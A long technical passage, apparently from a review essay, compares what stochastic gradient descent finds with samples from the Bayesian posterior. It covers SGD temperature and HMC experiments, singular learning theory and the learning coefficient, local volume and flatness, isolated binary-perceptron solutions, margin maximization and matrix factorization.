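*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives SGD a temperature proportional to η/(nB), where η is the step size and B is the batch size, if batches are much smaller than the training set and the noise changes slowly as the weights move. Doubling η would then have the same effect on the temperature as halving B.

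Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei developed a more modest version in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016). With a constant step size, SGD first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. They treat the distribution of the points it visits as an approximation to the posterior, and choose SGD's settings to make that approximation as good as possible. Their claim covers only the area around a single minimum, and does not imply that SGD reaches distant minima in proportion to their posterior probability.

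Even near a single minimum, whether SGD samples from the posterior depends on how its noise varies with direction. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as steeply in one direction as in another. The posterior is ten times as wide in the flatter direction, and noise of equal strength in all directions reproduces that shape. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, a common model for SGD, the stronger noise in the steep direction cancels the stronger pull toward the minimum, and SGD's iterates spread equally in both directions. The noise also changes with position. At a point that fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stays at the first such point it reaches.

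Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) raise a related objection in *Almost Bayesian*. Mandt and colleagues' analysis requires the loss to be quadratic around its minimum, like a bowl, but neural network minima usually have directions in which the loss is completely flat.

Langevin dynamics can also take too long to sample from the posterior. Its distribution depends on the starting point until it has had time to move between valleys, and that time grows roughly as exp(h/T) for a barrier of height h. With h = 0.5 and T = 0.01, that factor is about 5 × 10^21. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the problem as an order of limits. Running forever and then removing the noise gives the posterior at zero temperature. If the noise is removed first, the result is ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps, which can get stuck and end somewhere else.

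Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far weights travel late in training. Under plain random motion, distance grows as time to the power 0.5. They found an exponent of 0.49 for a language model with 33 million weights, but only 0.004 for the image classifier ResNet18. At that rate, training ResNet18 a thousand times longer would increase the distance by about 3%, far too little to explore the posterior.

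Finally, the stationary formula assumes infinitely small steps. Exact samplers correct the error from larger steps by rejecting some of them, but SGD accepts every step. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) switched off the rejections in another gradient-based sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Raising the step size tenfold barely changed the log-likelihood of its predictions, from −0.331 to −0.341, but raising it fiftyfold lowered it to −0.895. The error from finite steps can therefore be negligible or severe, depending on the settings.

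### Sampling the posteriors of real networks

If SGD approximated the posterior well, the two should make similar predictions, but *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reported that predictions averaged over its posterior samples were systematically worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Cooling the posterior to a temperature well below 1, which concentrates it more on the weights that fit best, improved the predictions. This became known as the cold posterior effect.

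The sampler was open to doubt because it used a form of Langevin dynamics without rejections. A blog post, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), raised the question of whether the fault lay with the Bayes posterior or the Langevin sampler. Izmailov and colleagues addressed this with HMC, which rejects bad steps and is guaranteed to sample correctly in the long run. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they ran three chains on 512 specialized processors, with 70,248 gradient steps over 40,960 images for each sample. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data by SGD.

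At temperature 1, the averaged HMC predictions were more accurate than those of a single SGD network or an average over 50 SGD networks, on two image collections and on film reviews. The comparison with 50 networks is fairer because averaging itself improves accuracy. On the film reviews, no other temperature tested did better than 1. The paper traces the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The effect disappeared when augmentation was switched off.

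Later work complicates this explanation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites a study in which the effect persisted even with a likelihood that properly accounts for augmentation, and notes that the conditions for the effect are hard to pin down. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) suggest that standard Bayesian models assume far more label noise than carefully labelled benchmarks contain, so cooling would correct a wrong assumption about the data. If so, a poor result at temperature 1 does not show that SGD has a beneficial bias that random sampling lacks, because guess and check with zero training error assumes no label noise.

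SGD and the posterior differed most on altered images. Izmailov and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, at five levels of intensity, to the CIFAR-10 test set. HMC was the worst of the methods they compared, and at high intensities even a single SGD network beat HMC's average. Two learners can agree on ordinary test images and still behave differently on others. This discrepancy affects arguments about how a trained network acts in unfamiliar conditions, but not theorems about average test error.

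On ordinary test data, the averaged predictions of SGD networks were about as close to HMC's as those of Langevin sampling, a method designed to sample from the posterior. HMC's performance also changed little across a wide range of prior widths and three families of prior, which suggests that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the exact distribution of the weights does.

Even this reference posterior is approximate. By standard checks, separate chains agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly not mixed. The networks also used smooth activation functions and replaced batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling signals that makes the outputs for different training examples depend on each other.

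### Free energy and the learning coefficient

HMC samples from the posterior, which takes a lot of computation. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which uses the geometry of the loss to predict where the posterior will concentrate. Classical statistics assumes that the posterior narrows to a bell-shaped peak around one best setting of the weights. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings compute the same function.

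The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define λ by the rate at which this volume shrinks. Apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ as ε → 0.

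With two weights and the loss a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For the loss a⁴, λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks these regions by factors of 10,000, 100 and 10. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of weights, and redundant weights reduce it. λ is therefore an effective count of parameters, and a low value means a simple solution.

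The posterior weight of a region W, before rescaling, is exp(−F), where F is the free energy:

F(W) ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss at the best point in the region. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. Because the first term grows faster with n than the second, the posterior can favor simpler regions with higher loss when data are scarce, but shifts toward regions with lower loss as data accumulate.

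Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and region B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 10. At n = 1,000, the loss term favours B by 20 and the complexity term favours A by 34.5, so A is exp(14.5), or about two million, times as probable as B under the posterior. The two regions are equally probable near n = 1,900, and by n = 4,000 B is more than 10^16 times as probable as A. This abrupt switch is a Bayesian phase transition. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lowest λ, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives its expected generalization error as λ/n.

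These results are exact only for Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* notes that Khan and Rue derived SGD as an approximation to a general Bayesian update rule, but such a derivation does not bound the approximation's error. The formula's n also has no direct counterpart in a single training run, where the data stay fixed while the number of steps grows.

### Phase transitions under SGD

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the correspondence in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their small network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. It represents each feature as an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687. The hexagon is more complex, with λ = 8.5, but has a lower loss of 0.0482.

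The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 600, and the switch occurred in posterior samples between 600 and 700. SGD runs on 1,000 examples plateaued for long periods at the same family of polygons. When the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated λ rose, as the theory suggests. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

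Instead, some runs went from the pentagon to a variant with one positive bias and ended there. The variant has a loss of 0.0618 and a λ of 8.5, the same λ as the hexagon, so the hexagon has the lower free energy at any number of examples, counting only the two main terms. Chen and colleagues suggest that a transition may fail to occur if the two regions lie far apart or a high barrier separates them. They propose that every transition under SGD has a Bayesian counterpart, but they do not claim that every Bayesian transition has an SGD counterpart, and their analysis was inconclusive for two of the SGD transitions they saw. A mismatch like the one between pentagon and hexagon can make C large.

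The pattern is similar in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 2.65 million weights on sequences of input-output pairs, each sequence generated by a hidden linear rule from a fixed set of M. A network can learn ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule, or it can memorize the M rules and do slightly better on the training distribution.

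For values of M from 16 to 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved to memorization. The free energy formula explains this if memorization has the lower loss and the higher λ. The estimates supported this explanation, since the λ of the memorizing solution rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where this behavior first appeared. Under the formula, the networks should always end up memorizing, but those with M of 362 or more never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether this was because the networks lacked capacity, because they needed more training, or because SGD really differs from Bayesian learning.

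Some stages of training go against the usual Bayesian sequence. Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ in a small language model and in a transformer for linear regression. They used changes in λ to divide training into stages, which mostly coincided with new abilities, such as predicting from pairs of adjacent words. But in two late stages of the regression model's training, λ fell while the model kept improving on typical sequences. If a later solution has both lower loss and lower λ, the two main terms of the formula favour it at every n, so they don't explain why a Bayesian learner would pass through the earlier one. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms can allow such transitions, and Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation open.

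*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) clarifies one reason why SGD might drift toward low λ. It studies a learner that has already reached zero loss and moves among the fitting solutions under small, uniform noise. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on both axes, with λ = 1/2 on the axis where b = 0 and λ = 1/4 on the axis where a = 0. On the first axis, the valley gets wider toward the crossing point, and noise pushes the weights out of its narrow parts. This creates an average pull of about 2/a toward the crossing point. The pull grows without limit as a approaches zero, and the learner reaches the second axis and stays there.

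Larsson's calculation suggests that in general such a learner moves to solutions of lower and lower λ until it reaches the lowest one it can without leaving the zero-loss set. This preference is weaker than the posterior's, which covers solutions anywhere. The result identifies the limiting motion but does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it. It also requires a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and does not extend to noise that follows the curvature.

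Hennick and De Baerdemacker's prediction accounts for SGD's limited access to solutions. In their theory, SGD settles locally into a posterior whose temperature depends on λ and on how freely the weights can move in that region. They trained many copies of a small network on a synthetic two-class problem and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did, but the two distributions almost coincided after the posterior was corrected for limited access. They tuned a length scale in this correction by comparing the theory with the SGD results, so the agreement is partly due to fitting. The theory also doesn't cover Adam.

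As of 2026, the theory's transitions and those of SGD are still only "conjecturally related", as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) puts it. Some recent work does not require a global match between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of the weights that training reached. This can describe the structure of the solution SGD found, but not how likely SGD was to find it.

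## Solution volume, flatness and basins of attraction

The chance that gradient descent ends at a particular solution depends on how many starting points lead there, which can differ greatly from how much of weight space the solution fills. These quantities are easy to confuse because researchers use "volume", "flatness" and "basin" to mean several different things. The volume hypothesis also has more than one version. The version given earlier is about solutions that fit the training data and generalize well. Pakman and colleagues contrast it with others, including the one Scherlis and Belrose use, that are about the volume of regions with low training loss.

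### Four quantities and what each one determines

A function's total volume, summed over every region of weight space that computes it, is its prior probability, P(f). Guess and check returns each function that fits the training data with probability proportional to P(f).

Local volume is the size of the region around one trained network where the loss or the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. A function's total volume can contain an enormous number of such regions. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the function, and a layer of 1,024 units has about 10^2640 orderings. When a noisy learner such as Langevin dynamics can move between two regions of equal loss, it spends time in each roughly in proportion to that region's local volume.

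Flatness usually means low curvature (small second derivatives of the loss) at a minimum. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that curves too sharply for its step size. This biases it toward flat regions, as the next section discusses.

For full-batch gradient descent, the probability of ending at a solution equals the probability of starting in its basin of attraction, the set of weights that lead to it. With SGD, a start near the edge of a basin can lead to different solutions, depending on which random batches are drawn.

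The four can differ even in a network with a single weight between 0 and 10. Suppose the loss is zero for weights from 1 to 3 (region A) and from 7 to 7.5 (region B), and that the two regions compute different functions. Everywhere else the loss is positive, with a ridge at 3.5 that slopes down toward A on one side and toward B on the other.

| Quantity | A | B | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|
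| Total volume | 2 | 0.5 | What guess and check returns: A in 80% of runs |
| Local volume | 2 | 0.5 | How a noisy learner that can cross the ridge divides its time |
| Curvature | 0 | 0 | Which step sizes let gradient descent settle |
| Size of basin of attraction | 3.5 | 6.5 | Where gradient descent ends from a uniform start: A in 35% of runs |

Moving the ridge to 6.5 would raise gradient descent's chance of reaching A from 35% to 65% without changing the volume or curvature of either region. A function can also have a larger total volume than another but a smaller local volume. If four more intervals of length 0.5 computed the same function as B, that function's total volume would be 2.5, more than A's, although each interval would be a quarter of A's size.

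Gradient descent returns B in 65% of runs and random search in 20%, so C = 3.25 in the bounded-ratio test for functions. With tiny steps, gradient descent stops at the edge of whichever region it reaches, so 75% of runs end at exactly 1, 3, 7 or 7.5. Random search has zero probability of returning any of these four points, so no finite C exists for weights.

Scherlis and Belrose write the probability that training ends in a region as the region's volume, measured by the starting distribution, times the average concentration of trained networks there. In an example with two regions, A has four times B's volume, but gradient descent concentrates its results 7.4 times as densely in B, so training is more likely to end in B, by 65 to 35. They propose, as one version of the volume hypothesis, that the volume ratio outweighs the concentration ratio in real networks. The example shows that this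 could be false, so it needs evidence.

They also propose a "basin volume hypothesis", in which the probability that training ends in a basin is given by that basin's probability under the starting distribution. If a basin is defined as all the points that flow to a solution, this is almost true by definition. The hypothesis does not imply that large low-loss regions have large basins.

### Estimating local volume

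To estimate local volume, Scherlis and Belrose start at a trained network, pick a random direction in weight space, and use binary search to find the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to the possible outputs. In a network with n weights, the volume is the average of r^n over all directions, times the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Some weights have no effect on the outputs, so the region being measured can extend forever in those directions. To keep the result finite, they weight each point by its probability under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

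The average of r^n is hard to estimate because a few rare directions dominate it. For example, suppose an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes extends 1 unit along half of them and 10 units along the other half. Almost every random direction mixes the two kinds of axis and reaches the edge at about r = 1.41, but a ball with the same volume has a radius of 3.16. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1000, or about 350 orders of magnitude.

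The chance that an estimate is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m, so when two variants of the method disagree by a wide margin, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one. Scherlis and Belrose raised their estimates by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores. They still don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

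One experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. The first was trained normally. The second was "poisoned", meaning that its training also rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but generalized worse, and its local volume was smaller. The difference in volume appeared even when behaviour was measured only on ordinary training images, where the two networks perform alike.

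The result depends on when in training one measures. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. Local volume also shrank steadily as the language model Pythia 31M trained and improved. A small local volume can therefore reflect useful learning as well as overfitting, and comparisons are informative only between networks with similar training loss.

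These results fit the volume hypothesis but do not measure how often SGD finds either kind of network. The estimate is a lower bound on local volume, which is a lower bound on total volume, and neither bounds the size of the basin of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work estimate the basin's size directly, from the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights.

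### How more data changes local volume

A network trained on 60,000 images also fits any 60 of them, so it is one of the possible solutions when training on only those 60. Yet training on 60 images never produces a network that generalizes as well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used local volume to investigate why. They trained networks on different fractions of several datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, and measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on a given subset stayed below 0.1. They call this "basin volume", but it is a local volume, not the size of a basin of attraction.

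When the loss was computed on 60 digits, networks trained on those 60 had much larger local volumes than networks trained on all 60,000. But the networks trained on 60 digits classified only 67.5% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for those trained on the full set. Local volume is therefore a poor guide to generalization when data are scarce, though it helps explain which network training finds.

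As the dataset grows, almost every region shrinks, because more examples rule out more changes to the weights. The regions around networks trained on little data soon vanish, because those networks misclassify the new images. On MNIST, the largest distance r fell roughly as D^−0.18 for the networks that training found at each dataset size D. Ten times as much data cuts r by a third, which reduces the volume by more than 18,000 orders of magnitude in a network with 100,000 weights.

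None of this changes a function's prior probability. The low-loss region around a network contains many functions that agree on the training examples, and new examples eliminate some of them.

The pattern held on four image datasets, but on a two-class spiral problem and on modular arithmetic, at larger dataset sizes, training sometimes found networks with smaller volumes than those trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that such small regions may be so numerous that their total volume is large. This may be right, and the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. But if a large region supports the hypothesis and a small one can be explained by the existence of many others like it, measurements of local volume cannot refute the hypothesis. Refuting it requires an estimate of total volume, such as the density-of-states experiments covered later provide.

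Looking for small regions would not help, because most of them generalize badly. Adding mislabelled images shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. With the dataset held fixed, larger volume usually went with better accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that minimizes the worst loss near the current weights, increased both volume and accuracy.

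Arithmetic with remainders was again an exception. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply while the volume shrank. They cite evidence that the final networks are simple by other measures, such as how well they compress, so a simple function can occupy a small volume.

### Why rescaling changes flatness but not the function

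*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection to flatness. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can multiply all the weights in one layer by 10 and divide those in the next layer by 10 without changing the network's function.

A network with two weights, a and b, computes b × ReLU(ax) and is trained on one example with input 1 and output 1. For positive a, the loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero whenever ab = 1. The largest curvature in any direction at such a point is a² + b². This equals 2 at a = b = 1, but about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues prove that the curvature of almost any minimum of a ReLU network can be made arbitrarily large by rescaling its weights in this way. Each minimum also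 sits in a connected region of nearly constant loss that has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat when flatness is measured by volume, unless the volume is weighted by a probability distribution.

The objection applies to quantities measured around a single point. Local volume is one of these, and it depends on which rescaled copy of the network is measured, even with a Gaussian weighting. For example, if both weights start from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the starting density at (1, 1) is about 2 × 10^21 times the density at (10, 0.1). P(f) is unaffected because it already includes every rescaled copy.

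Training also won't necessarily reach a sharp copy. In this example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. To end at (10, 0.1), it would have to start with a² − b² near 100, which requires a to be about 10 or more. Under the same normal distribution, the chance of that is below 10^−22. So although flatness is not a property of the function, it could still correlate with generalization among the networks that training finds.

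Researchers responded with measures that rescaling cannot change. One of these, relative flatness, multiplies curvatures by products of the corresponding weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature in the direction of a is b², and multiplying it by a² gives 1 at both points. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes another measure, from Jang and colleagues, based on how the network's output probabilities change with its weights.

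Improved measures of flatness have not settled whether flatter solutions generalize better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied relative flatness and two other measures to image classifiers trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. Among networks trained without any of these, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test performance. But networks trained with them were often sharper than the others and still generalized better.

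The result for SAM and Fan and colleagues' finding that SAM increases local volume seem to conflict, but they can both be correct because the measures, networks and tasks differ. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) also cites a proof that minimizing sharpness can fail when the flattest models generalize badly.

### The binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is the clearest case in which the solutions that algorithms find differ from typical solutions. It is a single unit with n weights, each +1 or −1. It is trained on αn random patterns with random yes-or-no labels, where α is the density. For large n, solutions almost certainly exist when α is below about 0.833 and almost certainly don't when it is above.

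Almost all of these solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires flipping at least some fixed fraction of the weights. Gong and Li (2026) explain in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* why close neighbours are so rare. At any solution, the weighted sums for about √n of the patterns lie very close to the limit. Flipping one weight shifts every sum, and each of these patterns has a fixed chance of ending up on the wrong side. With n = 10,000, there might be 100 such patterns. If each stays on the right side half the time, all 100 do so with probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30. The chance that any of the 10,000 possible single flips gives another solution is then at most about 10^−26.

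Physicists predicted this isolation decades ago, but proofs are recent. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) proved it, under a technical assumption, for a symmetric version in which every weighted sum must lie between two limits. Gong and Li have now proved for both versions, at every density, that all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions are isolated, where c is a positive constant that depends on the density.

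Isolated solutions should be hard to find, since no nearby solution leads to them. Yet Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues reported in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) that several simple algorithms find solutions at densities up to limits between 0.69 and 0.75, in time almost proportional to the problem size. Starting from a solution found by one of these algorithms, they flipped one weight at a time and kept only flips that led to another solution. The walk travelled a distance proportional to n, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. Their non-rigorous calculations, based on a method from statistical physics, indicate that rare, extremely dense clusters of solutions exist at every density below the capacity.

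Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that when the ratio of patterns to weights is low enough, a cluster of solutions connected by flips of single weights stretches almost all the way across weight space. They also give an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in about n² steps, where n is the number of weights. It sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then chooses the rest in blocks, each by a majority vote among the patterns that still need the most correction. The cluster contains a vanishing share of all solutions, so guess and check would almost never find one of its members.

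*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian patterns, no stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability above about 0.84. An algorithm is stable here if a tiny change to the patterns changes only a small fraction of its output. If a stable algorithm almost always finds some solution, its chance of finding an isolated one tends to zero as n grows.

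Together with Gong and Li's theorem, this means that nearly every output of such an algorithm lies in a set that guess and check reaches with probability at most e^(−c√n). C must therefore be at least about e^(c√n), which grows without limit as n increases. The bounded-ratio test therefore cannot extend any theorem about typical solutions to these algorithms, however small a failure rate the theorem guarantees at a fixed size.

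The rare solutions can also generalize better than typical ones. Baldassi and colleagues found this for their algorithms' solutions when another binary perceptron supplied the labels. They saw something similar in a multilayer network with binary weights, which reached a test error of 1.25% on MNIST. Generalization got worse as a random walk moved the weights away from the solution the algorithm had found.

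These algorithms are not SGD, and this isolation depends on weights that can take only two values. With continuous weights, a network that classifies every training example with a positive margin always has other solutions next to it. The perceptron results prove that an efficient learner can systematically avoid typical solutions, but they don't prove that SGD does so in ordinary networks.

Several questions about the perceptron are still open. According to Gong and colleagues, efficient algorithms have been proven to work only at densities up to 0.1, far below the 0.75 reached in experiments. They expect several other known algorithms to be stable but have not proved it. They also suggest that isolated solutions take exponential time to find, but this relies on an unproven rule of thumb about which algorithms low-degree polynomials can imitate. Abbe and colleagues ask whether the wide cluster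 is unique, and whether efficient algorithms stop working at the density where it disappears.

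## What gradient descent prefers among solutions that fit

In linear regression, gradient descent can return an exact draw from the posterior because training leaves part of the starting weights unchanged. But with the logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no classification, gradient descent turns a linear model toward the same classifier regardless of its starting weights.

### Margin maximization

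Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and its two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are both labelled "yes". It fits both examples whenever w₁ and w₂ are positive. Only the direction θ of the weight vector affects the output, so the classifiers that fit are those with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. The margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, is the smaller of cos θ and sin θ.

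Guess and check with Gaussian weights returns every direction in that quadrant with equal probability. Its margin averages (4/π)(1 − 1/√2), or about 0.37.

Gradient descent on the loss log(1 + e^−w₁) + log(1 + e^−w₂) never reaches a minimum, because the loss approaches zero only as both weights go to infinity. With steps of size 1, each weight w grows by 1/(1 + e^w) per step. The smaller weight grows faster, so it catches up. Both weights approach log t after t steps, so the direction of the weight vector tends to 45 degrees and the margin tends to 0.71, the largest possible.

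From standard normal starting weights, more than 99% of gradient descent runs are within 0.1 degrees of the diagonal after 1,000 steps. Guess and check gets that close in about one of every 450 draws that fit the data, so C in the bounded-ratio test is already about 450, and it grows without limit as training continues. For a new input 30 degrees below the horizontal axis, gradient descent eventually answers "yes" in every run, while guess and check answers "yes" in two runs out of three.

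Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this happens for any data that a linear classifier can separate. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with an exponential tail like that of the logistic loss, and the steps must be small enough for stable training. From any starting point, the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

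where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example x, after flipping the signs of the "no" examples. This vector points in the direction of the largest margin. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so it becomes negligible as the weights grow.

The proof relies on the exponential tail. Each example contributes to the weight update with a coefficient of about exp(−w·x). If w·x is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first coefficient is about 22,000 times as large. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights become a positive combination of them, which identifies the max-margin direction.

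The direction can converge extremely slowly. Suppose (1, 0) appears twice in the training set. The max-margin direction is still 45 degrees, but the weights now approach log 2t and log t. The direction is off by 2.7 degrees after a thousand steps, 1.4 after a million and 0.7 after a trillion, while the loss falls as 2/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that slow margin growth explains why further training often helps after the training error reaches zero. In their image classifier, though, the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9% between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, while the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003.

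Part of the contrast with guess and check comes from the stopping rule. In the two-example problem, guess and check stops at zero errors, while gradient descent continues to lower the loss. Suppose guess and check also had to reach a total loss of 0.001. Both weights would have to be around 7.6. Gaussian draws that large are so rare that nearly all successful draws would lie close to the smallest sufficient weights, which point along the diagonal, and most would fall within 4 degrees of it. Guess and check would need about 10^27 draws to succeed, while gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps. The two learners can therefore find fairly similar solutions when compared at equal training loss, even if their solutions differ at equal training error, but this depends on a prior that strongly penalizes large weights.

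### Matrix factorization

In a model with more than one layer, the gap between the learners depends on the network's shape. Alexander and colleagues study the recovery of a hidden matrix W* from n measurements, each a known weighted sum of its entries. The model's estimate is a product of d weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, with hidden layers of width k and optionally an activation function between the matrices.

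In the experiments, W* is a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same row. Fifteen measurements leave 10 of the 25 dimensions undetermined, so many matrices fit. But a rank-one matrix of this size has only nine free parameters, so a learner biased toward low rank can fill in the rest. The generalization loss is the average squared error in the unmeasured directions.

Their theorem on width assumes an odd activation function, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no activation at all. The weights are independent draws from a symmetric distribution with mean zero, scaled so that signals keep their size as the network widens. For fixed loss thresholds,

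P(generalization loss < ε_gen | training loss < ε_train) − P(generalization loss < ε_gen) → 0 as k → ∞.

Fitting the data thus becomes no help at all. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

A 2 × 2 example shows why. If the hidden layer has one unit, every entry of W is a product aᵢbⱼ, so three entries determine the fourth by W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁/W₁₁. With k units, each entry is a sum of k such products, and this relation no longer holds. As k grows, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables by the central limit theorem. Measuring such a matrix along some directions gives no information about the directions orthogonal to those.

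For deeper networks and other odd activations, the proof treats column j of W as the network's output for the input eⱼ, which has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. In the infinite-width limit, these outputs are jointly Gaussian. Because the weight distribution is symmetric and the activation is odd, the outputs for two different eⱼ have zero covariance, which makes jointly Gaussian variables independent.

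Gradient descent from small weights behaves very differently. A matrix stretches space by different factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero ones. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate a classical result for a simplified version of the problem, in which a two-layer linear network sees uncorrelated inputs and its layers start out aligned with the target. Each singular value θ of the product then grows separately toward its target λ:

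dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

With a starting value of θ = 10^-6 and targets of 2 and 1, the larger singular value reaches 1.99 by time 10, while the smaller is still 0.02. At that point the network is close to rank one, and it adds the weaker direction only if the data require it and training continues.

For the measurement problem, Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem of Soltanolkotabi and others that covers two linear layers and measurements with the restricted isometry property, which means roughly that every low-rank matrix keeps its size when measured. Under these conditions, gradient descent with small steps reaches a generalization loss that shrinks with the scale of the starting weights, with a failure probability that falls exponentially in k. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, the two theorems together give the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

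The comparison uses very different weight scales for gradient descent and for guess and check. The guarantee for gradient descent requires a starting variance of at most about k^−13.5, before the usual division by layer width, while the guess-and-check theorem keeps the prior's variance fixed as k grows. If the prior's variance instead shrank toward zero at a fixed width, the rare draws that fit would concentrate on the smallest fitting weights, and in a two-layer linear product small weights favour low rank. Some of gradient descent's advantage may therefore come from starting with small weights rather than from following the gradient.

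Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for a linear network of depth d and a target of rank one and norm one, guess and check achieves a generalization loss below a constant times ε_train, except with probability of order 1/d. This result again requires the measurements to have the restricted isometry property.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying many random matrices makes one direction dominate. For 5 × 5 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the largest singular value to the next grows by about 15% per layer, so after 50 layers it is typically around 1,000. The product is then almost exactly rank one before the learner sees any data. Two rank-one matrices that give nearly the same measurements must be close, because their difference has rank at most two and the measurements preserve its size. Almost every deep product that fits is therefore close to W*.

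The ratio grows more slowly in wider networks. For 100 × 100 matrices it grows by only about 0.5% per layer, so it takes roughly 1,400 layers to reach 1,000. The constant in the depth theorem therefore depends on k, and the theorem is informative only for networks that are deep compared with their width.

The theorems also use different priors. The depth theorem rescales every draw so that the whole product has norm one, and the width theorem does not, so together they do not describe a single learner as its shape changes. Alexander and colleagues also note that neither theorem gives its constants, and that the width theorem fixes ε_train in advance, which leaves open whether a strict enough threshold at each width would make guess and check generalize. They prove a version without a fixed threshold, but under much stronger assumptions.

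The experiments agree with both theorems. Gradient descent generalized well at every width tested with linear and tanh networks, while guess and check generalized worse as width increased and better as depth increased. The same trends appeared for leaky ReLU, which the theory does not cover, although gradient descent also did less well there.

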